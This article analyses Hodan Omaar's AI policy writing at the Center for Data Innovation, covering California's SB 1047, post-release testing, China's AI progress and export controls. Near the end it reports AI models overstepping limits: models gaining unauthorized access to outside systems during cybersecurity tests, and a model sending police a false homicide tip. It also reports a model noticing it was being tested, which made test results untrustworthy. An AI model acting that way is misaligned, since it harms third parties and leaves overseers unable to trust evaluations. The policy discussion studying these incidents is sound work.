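# Hodan Omaar's AI policy analysis at the Center for Data Innovation

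## Omaar's role at the Center for Data Innovation

Hodan Omaar is a technology policy analyst who wrote about artificial intelligence for the Center for Data Innovation from 2020 until 2026. The Center is the data and AI unit of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank on technology policy. Omaar's early subjects included supercomputers, quantum technology and the use of AI in hospitals and government offices. From 2024 on, Omaar wrote more about whether governments should regulate the most capable AI models, how officials should test them, and how the United States should compete with China.

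### Career

Omaar had a background in economics and auditing before working on AI policy. ITIF's staff biography, *Hodan Omaar*, lists an M.A. in economics and mathematics from the University of Edinburgh. The OECD's 2021 speaker page, also titled *Hodan Omaar*, describes the jobs that followed. In London, Omaar was a senior consultant on technology and risk management and audited firms' IT security and management controls, which means checking whether a company's stated safeguards work in practice. In Berlin, Omaar was a "crypto-economist" and built a financial model for storing data on a blockchain, a database that many computers maintain jointly.

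Omaar's earliest article on the Center for Data Innovation's list of U.S. pieces for 2020 is dated May 5 and covers federal rules on exchanging health data. Omaar was a policy analyst in 2021 and a senior policy analyst by May 2023. By April 30, 2024, Omaar was a senior policy manager, the title the Center for Data Innovation (2024) used in a press release on a Senate AI bill.

The end of the job is harder to date because ITIF's biography lists Omaar as a "former senior policy manager" without a departure date. The last item on ITIF's *Publications* page for Omaar is an April 26, 2026, article on Japan's draft code for AI and intellectual property. By the end of July, the Center for Data Innovation's author page, *Hodan Omaar*, also included the word "former". Omaar probably left between those two dates, although the article could have appeared after the departure.

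By March 2026, ITIF was advertising online for an *Associate Director, AI Policy* to "lead and expand" its AI work. ITIF (2026) announced on June 1 that Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a former Virginia state legislator, had taken a post with that title, but did not present her as Omaar's replacement. Omaar was still appearing publicly as senior policy manager in February 2026, so the advertisement is weak evidence that her post was vacant.

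Before 2024, Omaar wrote often about public investment in computing, and also about AI in health care, education and government. *How the United States Can Increase Access to Supercomputing*, a December 2020 report, estimated that researchers wanted about three times as much time on the machines of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy as the two agencies could supply. Omaar recommended spending $10 billion over five years, with at least $500 million a year for the NSF and $1.5 billion a year for the Department of Energy. Omaar argued that the NSF should first measure how each state uses its machines, then build in states with plenty of AI research and few computers. Omaar reasoned that researchers who don't use the computers already in their state lack grants, so another machine would not help them. A 2023 report made a similar case for federal funding of quantum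 technology, which uses the behavior of matter at very small scales for computing, sensing and secure communication.

### ITIF and its outlook

Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and ran it for two decades. Daniel Castro, who founded and directs the Center for Data Innovation, succeeded him as president on May 4, 2026 (ITIF, 2026). According to *About the Center*, the Center's staff work in Washington, London and Brussels to promote policies that "maximize the benefits of data-driven innovation".

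ITIF's statement of principles calls innovation "almost always a force for good" and says public policy should almost always err on the side of encouraging it. ITIF accepts that regulation has a place, but thinks it should achieve its purpose while hindering innovation as little as possible. *Data Innovation*, ITIF's overview of its work in the field, adds a principle at least as important for AI, that the spread and use of a technology through the economy matter more than its invention. Together, these principles lead to the Center's usual advice on AI, which is to get it into use faster and regulate harms for which there is evidence. According to ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation* page, some public worries about AI are legitimate, others are not, and many need no immediate regulatory response.

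In May 2023, after a Senate subcommittee discussed a national AI regulator that would license companies making AI, the Center for Data Innovation published Omaar's statement *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision-Making*, which opposed both the regulator and the licenses. Omaar argued that no single agency regulates all human decisions because a regulator has to know the industry, and harm in consumer finance differs from harm elsewhere. She said the same should hold when software makes the decision.

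That argument works well for a loan-scoring program but less well for a general-purpose model, which a bank, a hospital and a hacker can all use. A banking supervisor can examine the loan decision, but no regulator is specifically responsible for the underlying model, and some of the dangers people fear from it are not specific to any industry. Omaar dismissed the most extreme of those fears. In June 2023 the Center for Data Innovation published her commentary "Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous As Preparing for an Alien Invasion". ITIF's more recent tone is milder. In September 2026 Castro wrote that AI presents real risks that warrant serious investment in testing and monitoring, but he still found no clear empirical basis for claims of an imminent existential threat, according to the summary in ITIF's *Daniel Castro*.

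### Who pays

ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists about sixty donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Five are foundations, one appears only as "Anonymous", and most of the others are companies and trade associations. The donors include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, which all build large AI models, and D-Wave, which makes quantum computers. They also include Nvidia, which sells the advanced chips that the United States keeps from China through export controls (government limits on selling certain goods to certain countries). The list does not name OpenAI.

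ITIF has donors with money at stake in nearly everything Omaar wrote about. It is hard to tell from the outside how much that matters, because ITIF doesn't publish amounts, and a company on the list may have given $11,000 or several million. ITIF also says that its code of ethics includes editorial independence. The donors' interests sometimes conflict, too. Disney, Universal Music and the Motion Picture Association fund ITIF alongside AI developers, whom they often oppose on copyright. The donor list is a reason to check Omaar's arguments carefully, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

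### How an analyst there reaches Washington

March 2025 is a convenient month to look at, because Omaar used several routes within two weeks.

On March 14 Omaar (2025) sent the White House science office the Center's comments on a planned AI Action Plan. This is the most formal channel, in which an agency requests comments, anyone may answer, and officials read the answers while they draft. Omaar's cover letter lets the government reuse the text without attribution, so a federal plan could include sentences from the filing without naming their source.

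On March 20 Omaar spoke to reporters about Chinese AI at a webinar of the National Press Foundation, which trains journalists. A class on quantum computing and AI followed four days later in ITIF's *Tech Policy 202* (2025), a free seminar series open only to congressional and federal staff. ITIF states that the course is not meant to advocate its positions. The teachers may well keep to that, but ITIF chooses the topics, and the series makes its analysts familiar to the people who draft bills.

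The next day, March 25, Omaar briefed Senate staff on working with South Korea on quantum technology. ITIF's *U.S.-ROK Cooperation and Leadership in Batteries and Quantum Technologies* (2025) has a photo caption in which Omaar "briefs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee". The event description on the same page specifies that the audience was the committee's staff and that the host was the National Bureau of Asian Research, a policy research organization, with support from the Korea Foundation. Kwon and Omaar (2025) had just written a chapter on the same subject for the same host, in *U.S.-ROK Collaboration to Advance Quantum Technology and Industry*. In the chapter's first section, Jae Young Kwon describes South Korea's quantum policies and industry and looks for opportunities to cooperate.

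Omaar also writes long reports and short articles. The reports take the most work and tend to include a number that the press can repeat. ITIF published Omaar's quantum report, *The US Approach to Quantum Policy* (2023), on October 10, 2023, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, covered it within a week. The headline, which ITIF reposted as *CDI Urges Fresh $2.6B of Funding for US Quantum Push* (2023), was about the money. The short articles are quicker to produce. They respond to a bill or a news story and usually make one recommendation. On March 20, 2026, for instance, Omaar presented Utah as a model for AI in health care because the state uses regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can try out a product under supervision while the regulator relaxes some rules.

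Omaar's work also includes panels on Capitol Hill, including one she moderated in the Capitol Visitor Center on March 5, 2026. It covered content provenance, meaning technical records of where a photo or video came from and who has altered it. ITIF's *Context Matters* (2025) lists speakers from Adobe, Google, Qualcomm and the verification company Truepic, along with a retired FBI image specialist. The advance notice from the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, named Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, as keynote speakers. Adobe, Qualcomm and Google's parent Alphabet are ITIF donors. An event like this brings companies and legislators together around the companies' technical standard, under a think tank's name.

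Talks to journalists differ in that the analyst may face opponents. In February 2026 Omaar joined a second webinar, on AI and copyright, which the Copyright Alliance helped to sponsor. According to the National Press Foundation's *Navigating Copyright and the Future of Media in the Age of AI* (2026), Omaar responded to the moral complaint that AI companies profit from creative labor without permission. Omaar said the same complaint could be made about almost any other kind of company and the situation is not new, so anyone who wants to update the law should "do it consistently". Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, saw the market differently. AI developers have been signing licensing deals, which suggests to Barnett that they doubt they would win in court. Barnett also warned that if they do win, free information may get worse while reliable information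 moves behind paywalls. Omaar's comparison does not rebut that warning, and someone who accepts the comparison could still conclude that the other companies should pay as well.

ITIF publishes a long list of policy successes, including a 2019 law on open government data that it says "reflected" the Center's call for one. Such claims show that ITIF asked for something and the government later did it, but not that ITIF caused the change, since other people were usually asking for it too.

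### Whose view a document states

The Center publishes so many kinds of documents that it is easy to credit Omaar with too much. The signature is the best guide to whose views a document represents. The March 2025 comments open "On behalf of the Center for Data Innovation" and state what the institution wanted from the administration. Omaar signed them and presumably wrote much of them, but an analyst who disagreed with a recommendation would still have had to sign. An article under Omaar's byline is better evidence of Omaar's views because it contains an argument Omaar made in public, but it appeared on an employer's website and may not show what Omaar thought in private.

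Filings that Castro signed alone are attributable to Castro and the Center, not to Omaar. The same is true of everything ITIF has published on AI since Omaar left, including Castro's articles from autumn 2026.

Outside readers cannot tell which parts of Omaar's jointly written work are hers. She and Castro both signed comments on explainable AI in 2020. Omaar and Davis (2023), written with Sean Davis Jr., an analyst at ITIF's clean energy center, responded to a White House request on AI priorities. Press releases quote Omaar's words, but the Center decided to issue them. The questions she asked as moderator of the provenance panel do not commit her to any position.

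### Terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. That definition is too vague for a statute, so several laws instead cover models whose *training compute* exceeds 10^26 operations. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often given in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common way to estimate it is to multiply six operations by the number of adjustable values in the model and the number of text fragments it trains on. A model with a trillion such values and 17 trillion fragments comes out at about 10^26. Training compute is useful to lawmakers because developers can calculate it before they start training, but it doesn't directly measure what the model can do, which is the concern of these laws.

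Those adjustable values are the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. An *open model* has weights that anyone can download. People often call this "open-source AI", as ITIF did in the title of a Capitol Hill panel in December 2025, though the term strictly requires more than the weights. Developers cannot recall downloaded copies or monitor how people use them, so rules that hold developers responsible for later misuse are especially burdensome for open models.

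An *AI safety institute* is a government body that studies and tests AI systems but does not make law. The American one is part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Such institutes can test a model before its release (*pre-deployment evaluation*) or periodically check how a system performs in actual use (*post-deployment evaluation*).

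*Preemption* means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress can replace state laws with a national rule, or it can override them and put very little in their place. Without preemption, a developer may have to follow one set of safety rules in California and a slightly different set in New York. Omaar made this complaint about the two states' AI safety laws.

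## SB 1047 and the case for testing AI after release, 2024 to early 2025

On February 7, 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier models in California. The original text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), concerned models with a "hazardous capability". This meant models that would make it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered models that could do that much damage by acting on their own in ways that would be criminal for a human, and models that posed other threats of similar severity.

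Omaar criticized the bill the same month in ITIF's *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*. Omaar argued that the federal government should set the rules, not California, and that developers could not realistically comply by either of the bill's two routes.

### The two routes

On the first route, a developer certified before training that the model would be safe. The developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. One way was to determine that the planned model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be harmless.

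Omaar objected that nobody knows how a model will perform before it exists, and quoted an academic paper on frontier regulation that described uncertainty even about what existing systems can do. Developers would also sign the certification under penalty of perjury. Omaar wrote that the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, "could seemingly hold them liable for a felony" if other people later misused the model in ways the developers could not predict.

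A developer who could not certify took the second route, which had nine steps:

1. Protect the model against theft and misuse.
2. Be able to shut it down completely.
3. Implement all "covered guidance".
4. Write a safety and security protocol.
5. Make sure staff follow it.
6. Give the state a copy.
7. Review it every year.
8. Send the state any changes within ten business days.
9. Refrain from training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remains.

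Omaar called this regime "entirely impractical" and singled out two of the steps. One was the shutdown, which had to reach all copies and derivatives of the model. The other was following covered guidance, which included applicable advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the new state office and other standards bodies, plus any practice that experts in universities or nonprofits commonly recognized.

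### What the text required

Omaar's objection to covered guidance holds up well. Experts disagree about AI safety, and the bill required developers to implement all the applicable guidance without explaining what to do when parts of it conflicted. Omaar was also right that one part of the definition of a covered model made little sense. It covered models below "the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" if they had similar general capability, without specifying either the threshold or the benchmark. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzes the March 20 version of the bill, gives the definition without that clause.

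Omaar's account of the two routes omits how a developer could move from one to the other. A developer on the second route had to test the model after training and could then certify it as safe based on the results. Even if the model failed to qualify, the developer could sell it with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained. So no developer had to certify a model as safe before training, although the ninth step did require some forecast of the model's capabilities and their risks. The nine steps also look less formidable individually, since five of them concern a single document.

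Still, the first route was probably of little use to the companies the bill targeted. A company training a model to outperform every existing one can hardly promise that the model will score lower than a harmless predecessor, so those companies would almost always have started on the second route.

The felony claim is the weakest part of the article. A developer who lied in the certification could have faced a perjury charge. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from another Washington think tank, quotes California's standard for perjury, which requires the defendant to have known that the statement was false. A sincere forecast that turns out wrong doesn't meet that standard, and neither does someone else's misuse of the model.

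The Frontier Model Division had no power to prosecute anyone either. It could review certifications, issue guidance and advise the Attorney General, who could bring a civil suit for up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, or 30 percent for later violations. Omaar hedged her claim with "seemingly", but the bill's text gave little support even to the hedged version. The remaining worry, which Brookings also mentions, is that an ambitious prosecutor would bring charges anyway.

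Omaar left out half of the bill's definition of shutdown. The duty covered copies on computers and storage devices "within custody, control, or possession of a person". This most naturally means that a developer had to be able to shut down the machines it owned or rented, but not other people's computers. The wording was less clear than Brookings suggests when it calls the early versions unambiguous on this point, because "a person" is not the same as "the developer". Anyone planning to publish an open model had good reason to want clearer wording.

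### Amendments and veto

In the final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the California Legislature rewrote most of what Omaar had criticized.

| Provision | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certification before training | Optional first route, under penalty of perjury | Removed |
| Outside guidance | Implement all of it | Consider it |
| Full shutdown | Copies on devices that "a person" controls | Only models and derivatives that the developer controls |
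| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, or similar in performance or general capability | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, plus costly modified versions |
| Main fines on developers | For any violation | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat to public safety |

Not all of the early changes to the bill were ones Omaar wanted. The March version protected developers who made a good-faith error if they reported it within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until they complied. By April 16, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had renamed the certification a "limited duty exemption" and put the yearly compliance statement under penalty of perjury too, which the February text had not done. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*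 (2024) proposed removing the exemption. The August amendments replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones and dropped the Frontier Model Division, according to Tech Policy Press's bill tracker.

It's hard to say how much Omaar influenced any of this. Many critics made similar points, and Brookings credits the limits on lawsuits filed before any harm occurs to a request from Anthropic. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

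### The case for testing after release

Omaar welcomed the veto but worried that legislators would now look for better ways to predict which models are dangerous. In October 2024, in *The United States Should Seize the Global AI Stage in California*, Omaar argued that better prediction would not be enough, because the harm a model does depends heavily on how people use it. For example, a model that is good at summarizing might summarize health information that someone uses to mislead the public, or scientific data that helps someone commit a crime, and it is unclear beforehand which is more likely or worse. Even rigorous tests before release will miss some of these harms.

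Omaar wanted AI safety institutes to test systems periodically while they are in use. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, so she said the institutes should also run a global system for tracking incidents and use actual failures to choose what to test next. She also wanted them to study users, because two people can read the same accurate summary and come away believing different things, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. She suggested measuring energy use as well.

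The institutes would need no enforcement power under this plan. They would publish their findings, and regulators would decide where a system may be used. Omaar hoped the United States would promote the idea at a San Francisco meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that November.

The premise is sound, but how far it supports the conclusion depends on the harm. If a chatbot gives garbled medical advice, officials can collect complaints, find the pattern and have the developer fix it. That doesn't work for the harms in SB 1047, where the first incident might be a chemical attack. Testing for dangerous capabilities is also a narrower task than Omaar supposed. Testers can check whether a model gives competent help with a particular weapon without foreseeing every use of the model. They may miss the ability, but they can look for it before release. With an open model, finding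 it after release is too late to keep the weights off the internet.

### The masked faces

Omaar's main example was face recognition. NIST has tested commercial face recognition algorithms since 2000. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, it tested how well they identified people wearing masks, and some algorithms that did well on bare faces did poorly on masked ones. Omaar concluded that systems that do well in controlled tests before deployment can have problems in the real world.

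The example is good evidence for watching what happens after release and using it to write better tests, but weaker evidence that the tests themselves have to wait until then. Events showed that masks mattered, and hardly any vendor would have thought to check for them in 2018. But once someone has thought of masks, a laboratory can test for them with a set of photographs, even on an algorithm that nobody has bought yet. Omaar conceded that NIST's masked-face evaluation was still a technical assessment of how well a system recognizes features.

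Face recognition is unusually easy to test. Two photographs show the same person or they don't, so NIST can count the errors and rank the vendors. Omaar saw that general-purpose models are different, so the October article adds incident tracking and user studies to NIST's method. The proposal closest to NIST's work was a test of how well commercial language models put complex health information into plain language. Omaar wrote that NIST had already built such a test for noncommercial systems. An institute could probably run it on commercial ones each year. Measuring how a model affects public trust is a much harder research problem, and Omaar did not propose a method.

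### Was SB 1047 based "solely" on tests before release?

In the October article Omaar described the flaw in SB 1047 as an attempt to identify risky systems "based solely on assessments made before deployment". As a description of the final bill, that is wrong. Developers did have to assess a model before releasing it, but several duties continued afterwards or began then:

- Each year the developer had to reevaluate its safeguards and, while the model remained in use, send the Attorney General a new assessment of the harm it could cause.
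- From 2026 an outside auditor had to check compliance every year, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy of the report.
- The developer had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it.
- Employees could warn the state about a dangerous model, even when their employer had broken no law.

The claim is defensible in a narrower form. The bill contained little of the post-deployment evaluation Omaar was asking for, although its incident reports resemble it. The bill covered models based on their training compute and cost, and made their release depend on an assessment done beforehand. Auditors would have checked whether a company kept its own rules, not how its model performed in settings such as hospitals.

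By March 2025 Omaar had widened the claim, writing in the Center's comments on the AI Action Plan that SB 1047 had relied "entirely" on pre-deployment assessments and had required developers to predict a model's harms "before training even began". The point about prediction fits the February 2024 text better than the passed bill. The February text required even a developer who did not certify a model to judge before training whether its hazardous capabilities posed an unreasonable risk. The passed bill dropped both the certification and that step. It still required a written protocol before training that included a testing procedure, so developers had to think ahead about the risks, but they assessed the model itself once it existed.

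### Advice to the Trump administration

Those comments, a 12-page filing that also covered export controls and AI adoption, made requests based on the October argument. Part 6 asked the administration to "preserve but refocus" the American AI Safety Institute. Omaar thought the institute's work on benchmarks and pre-deployment evaluation had value but had not given regulators what they needed to write good rules. She argued that without federal standards and data from real use, states would keep passing conflicting laws.

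Omaar asked for two databases and credited the idea to an April 2024 article by Castro. One would record incidents in which an AI system failed. The other would list weaknesses that someone could exploit, much as the government's National Vulnerability Database does for ordinary software. Omaar also proposed that the institute work with other countries on the safety of open models and help develop free testing tools. Omaar's precedents included Malcolm, a program for spotting suspicious network traffic that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA helped build, and SELinux, a computer security system from the National Security Agency.

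The models for the incident database were the Food and Drug Administration's records on medical devices and the National Transportation Safety Board's records on aviation. These are sensible models, but the FDA also reviews many devices before they go on sale, and another agency certifies aircraft designs before airlines fly them. Incident reports in those industries supplement advance approval, whereas Omaar presented the databases as an alternative to "restrictive regulations".

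### Testing before release in 2026

The government kept the institute, as Omaar had advised, under its new name, CAISI, and the institute continued to test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models available for testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A blog post, *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026), says these agreements also allow post-deployment assessment. That is a partial success for Omaar's proposal, though "post-deployment assessment" could mean anything from yearly tests to an occasional research project.

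An executive order, described by the law and policy site Just Security on June 5, 2026, soon added to the testing before release. It tells the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which the government reviews a model before release. Participation is formally voluntary. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) also calls it de facto licensing, which Omaar had opposed in 2023, and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. Because the framework is secret, they also can't judge how well it works.

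The main argument for such a review is that it gives defenders time. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed a voluntary version, in which developers would show CAISI a model with new capabilities a few weeks before its public release, so that officials can identify threats and prepare. A test after release can't provide those weeks. If a model is very good at breaking into computers, attackers can start using it on the same day as the evaluators. Omaar's October article doesn't answer this argument, because it treats early testing as a way of forecasting harm and doesn't consider that it could give defenders a head start.

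By 2026 much of the dispute was about whether the review should be mandatory. Just Security wanted it to be, because developers could opt out of a voluntary one. Ball and Frazier thought the administration lacked the authority to require it. The James Madison Institute warned that a mandatory review would become a political tool for whoever holds office.

Some harm also came before release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on July 30 that several Anthropic models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during pre-deployment cybersecurity tests. The test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Safety rules that begin at release would not cover such a case. The case also shows a risk of early testing, since the tests themselves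 gave the models the opportunity.

A second disclosure is more favorable to Omaar's argument. On October 9 Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it had released a year earlier, had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the incident to July 18, when the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On a page about the killing, the model used the police form to report a sighting of "someone matching the description", although the site gave no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated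 it.

This is the sort of failure Omaar had in mind, because it depended on an odd setting that the people writing the instructions had not thought of. Anthropic's pre-release tests of the same model, Haiku 4.5, had a further limitation, according to a passage of the company's report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In one set of extreme scenarios, the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behavior in real situations. A face recognition algorithm can't remark on being tested, but a general-purpose model can, which is a reason to check it in real use as well.

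The Philadelphia case also strengthens the argument for incident reporting. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. Through a national database like the one Omaar proposed, other developers could have learned that such tests need a rule about forms. SB 1047's 72-hour deadline probably would not have applied, because the bill counted only incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe. Even if it had applied, the 72 hours would have started only when Anthropic learned of the incident, so the deadline would not have shortened the weeks before then.

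## China, AI adoption and open models, August 2024 to spring 2026

In ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, published in August 2024, Omaar rejected the idea that Chinese companies merely copy American ones and wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before China caught up with the United States, and perhaps overtook it.

### The 2024 forecast

The Smith Richardson Foundation paid for the study as part of a series on Chinese industries. Omaar used three methods: case studies of two start-ups, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI; interviews and a roundtable with experts on Chinese AI, who could stay anonymous; and national data on papers, patents, talent and infrastructure. The main numbers were these:

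| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 1,944 | 9,500 |
| Investment in them, 2014–2024 | $86 billion | $605 billion |
| Papers on generative AI, 2023 | 12,450 | 12,030 |
| Places among the ten most-cited institutions in generative AI | 1 | 5 |
| Share of AI patents also filed in another jurisdiction | 4% | 32% |
| Origin of the top 2% of AI researchers, 2022 | 26% | 28% |
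| Notable machine learning models, 2023 | 15 | 61 |

Most of these figures favored the United States, so the forecast relied more on how fast some of them were changing. In 2019, 10 percent of the top researchers came from China and 35 percent from the United States. On SuperCLUE, a test of how well models handle Chinese, the best American model led the best Chinese one by six points in April 2024 and by four in June. But the test gave Chinese developers an advantage, and two months is a short time to judge a trend.

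The investment figures depend heavily on what counts as an AI company. The 1,944 Chinese firms come from Crunchbase, a commercial database. Elsewhere in the study, Omaar cites economists who found that Chinese government funds alone had put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms, more than twice the total in the table. The economists covered a longer period and used a broader definition, but the discrepancy is so large that it is hard to know how far ahead American investment was.

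Better data would not have settled the main question, because papers, patents and researchers are inputs, and a country can have plenty of them without producing a leading model. Counts of them also don't show when one country will pass another, and Omaar gave no date.

The case studies have aged better. Zhipu trained its language model to fill in hidden passages of text in sequence, which combined the methods behind Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT. Moonshot specialized in long documents and said in March 2024 that its chatbot, Kimi, could take in 2 million Chinese characters at once. Two years later Moonshot had the best open model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo,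 was 177.

Other measurements show a somewhat wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. According to *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even by accident, so the private results are probably more accurate.

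Omaar was therefore right that Chinese developers were catching up, and they got very close quickly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by SemiAnalysis, estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, four months after the study. But by spring 2026, Chinese developers still had not caught up with the newest American models. Omaar's forecast gave no date for when they would, so it can't be proved wrong even if China stays three months behind for a long time.

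### Getting AI into use

Omaar concluded from the study that the United States should try to stay ahead of China rather than hold it back. Half of the study's eight recommendations concerned the use of AI, including a national adoption plan and a tax credit for at least half of what employers spend on AI training. The March 2025 submission to the White House put adoption first among its seven parts.

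Omaar complained that President Biden's 2023 order on AI told agencies to use the technology but focused mostly on its risks. In the submission, Omaar cited Britain as a better model because its government planned to look for promising uses, pilot them and expand the ones that worked. The submission also described Xiaomi's "lights-out" phone factory in China, which runs around the clock without human workers. Omaar wanted each federal agency to write an adoption plan with the industries it deals with and to set ambitious public goals, such as a national challenge for AI in industrial robots.

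The most original part is a distinction between two uses of AI. AI for scientific discovery finds a new drug or produces a better weather model, while AI for "structural transformation" improves the system that delivers the drug or acts on the forecast, for instance by deciding which hospital gets scarce equipment. Omaar argued that structural transformation could help people sooner, and that government had to push it because investors see clearer profits in discoveries.

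The submission used the example of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who went to a nursing home to recover after breaking his leg and ankle in a fall. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, used an AI model to determine how long to cover his care, and allegedly stopped paying too soon. Omaar opposed both ignoring such systems and abandoning them, since administration makes up nearly a third of American health spending. The submission recommended research on tools like INVASE, from Cambridge, which uses two neural networks. One picks out the details of a patient's case that may have driven a decision, and the other checks how well those details explain what the insurer's model did.

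This is a strange example for the argument because nobody had to push UnitedHealthcare to adopt AI. It had a good financial reason to automate the decision, and the same reason to prefer short stays. INVASE could help in an appeal by showing that a model gave too little weight to a patient's injuries, but somebody would still have to make the insurer change the model. Omaar's general distinction still holds, since hospitals and disaster agencies do often lack the money or the incentive to fix their own systems. But the problem in the Lokken case was a lack of accountability, which more adoption would not have fixed.

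Omaar also proposed a National Data Foundation, modeled on the National Science Foundation. Britain was planning a library to catalog data that public bodies already held, but Omaar thought that in many fields the necessary data did not exist in usable form. The foundation would therefore pay people in both government and private industry to create it. It would also fund ways to share sensitive records without exposing anyone's identity. The submission did not include cost estimates.

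The procurement proposal was more modest. The White House budget office would write voluntary standard terms for buying AI, so that agencies and vendors would stop arguing over basic definitions. Small vendors would benefit most, because federal AI contracts went largely to companies in Virginia and New York. Omaar also worried that without American terms, agencies would borrow European ones, which require error-free and complete training data, something hardly any developer could promise.

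### Export controls

Omaar's advice on export controls contains a tension. The submission first argues that the controls barely slow China. Washington designed them to keep Chinese companies from training frontier models, but by 2025 much of the progress came from inference (running a trained model), which older chips can do. China had stockpiled Nvidia's A100 chips and could still buy the H20, which beat the more tightly controlled H100 on some inference tasks. Meanwhile, American chipmakers were losing one of their largest markets.

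Omaar then argues that the Commerce Department should tighten and widen its controls by restricting the memory chips that Chinese firms buy from South Korea, the connecting hardware from Europe, and the chipmaking tools from the Netherlands and Japan. She also wants the department to cover any product that uses American intellectual property, wherever it is made, and to stop resale through countries such as Malaysia.

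A government can consistently allow free exports to most of the world, restrict exports to China, and close gaps in those restrictions. But the inference argument conflicts with stricter controls. If old chips are good enough, cutting off new components gains little, and under stricter rules American firms would lose even more of the Chinese business whose loss Omaar regretted. Omaar's evidence on the H20 came from a ChinaTalk article, "Ban the H20", which drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The 2024 study was more consistent because it warned only against controls that were too strict.

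The best argument for controls is that computing power is the resource China lacks most, and Omaar's own study supports it. Of the 20 Chinese language models in research she cited, 17 were developed using Nvidia chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* puts the US share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about 75 percent and China's at about 15 percent, but notes that the Chinese figure is probably too low.

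Inference also needs a great deal of computing. Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it presented Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its capacity. An old chip may run a model well for one customer, but a company with millions of customers needs an enormous number of chips. The controls may not have caused this shortage, since a popular launch can overwhelm an American company as well. But the shortage is evidence against the claim that the shift to inference had made chips a minor obstacle.

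Companies that answered the same White House request disagreed on this. According to Lawfare, Anthropic wanted the government to strengthen the controls and extend them to less advanced chips. Anthropic and Nvidia both fund ITIF, so its donor list does little to explain Omaar's position on this subject.

### Open models as influence

Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights later the same month, which would let other companies run the model on their own machines. Omaar had written in March 2025 that giving a model away has political value because it builds lasting technical and commercial ties for the company or country behind it. DeepSeek was already a favorite among African developers. China had signed an AI cooperation agreement with the African Union in April 2024, while the United States had offered what Omaar called "vague commitments". The submission recommended economic partnerships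 with African governments like those Washington had with India, and advised against undue restrictions on open models.

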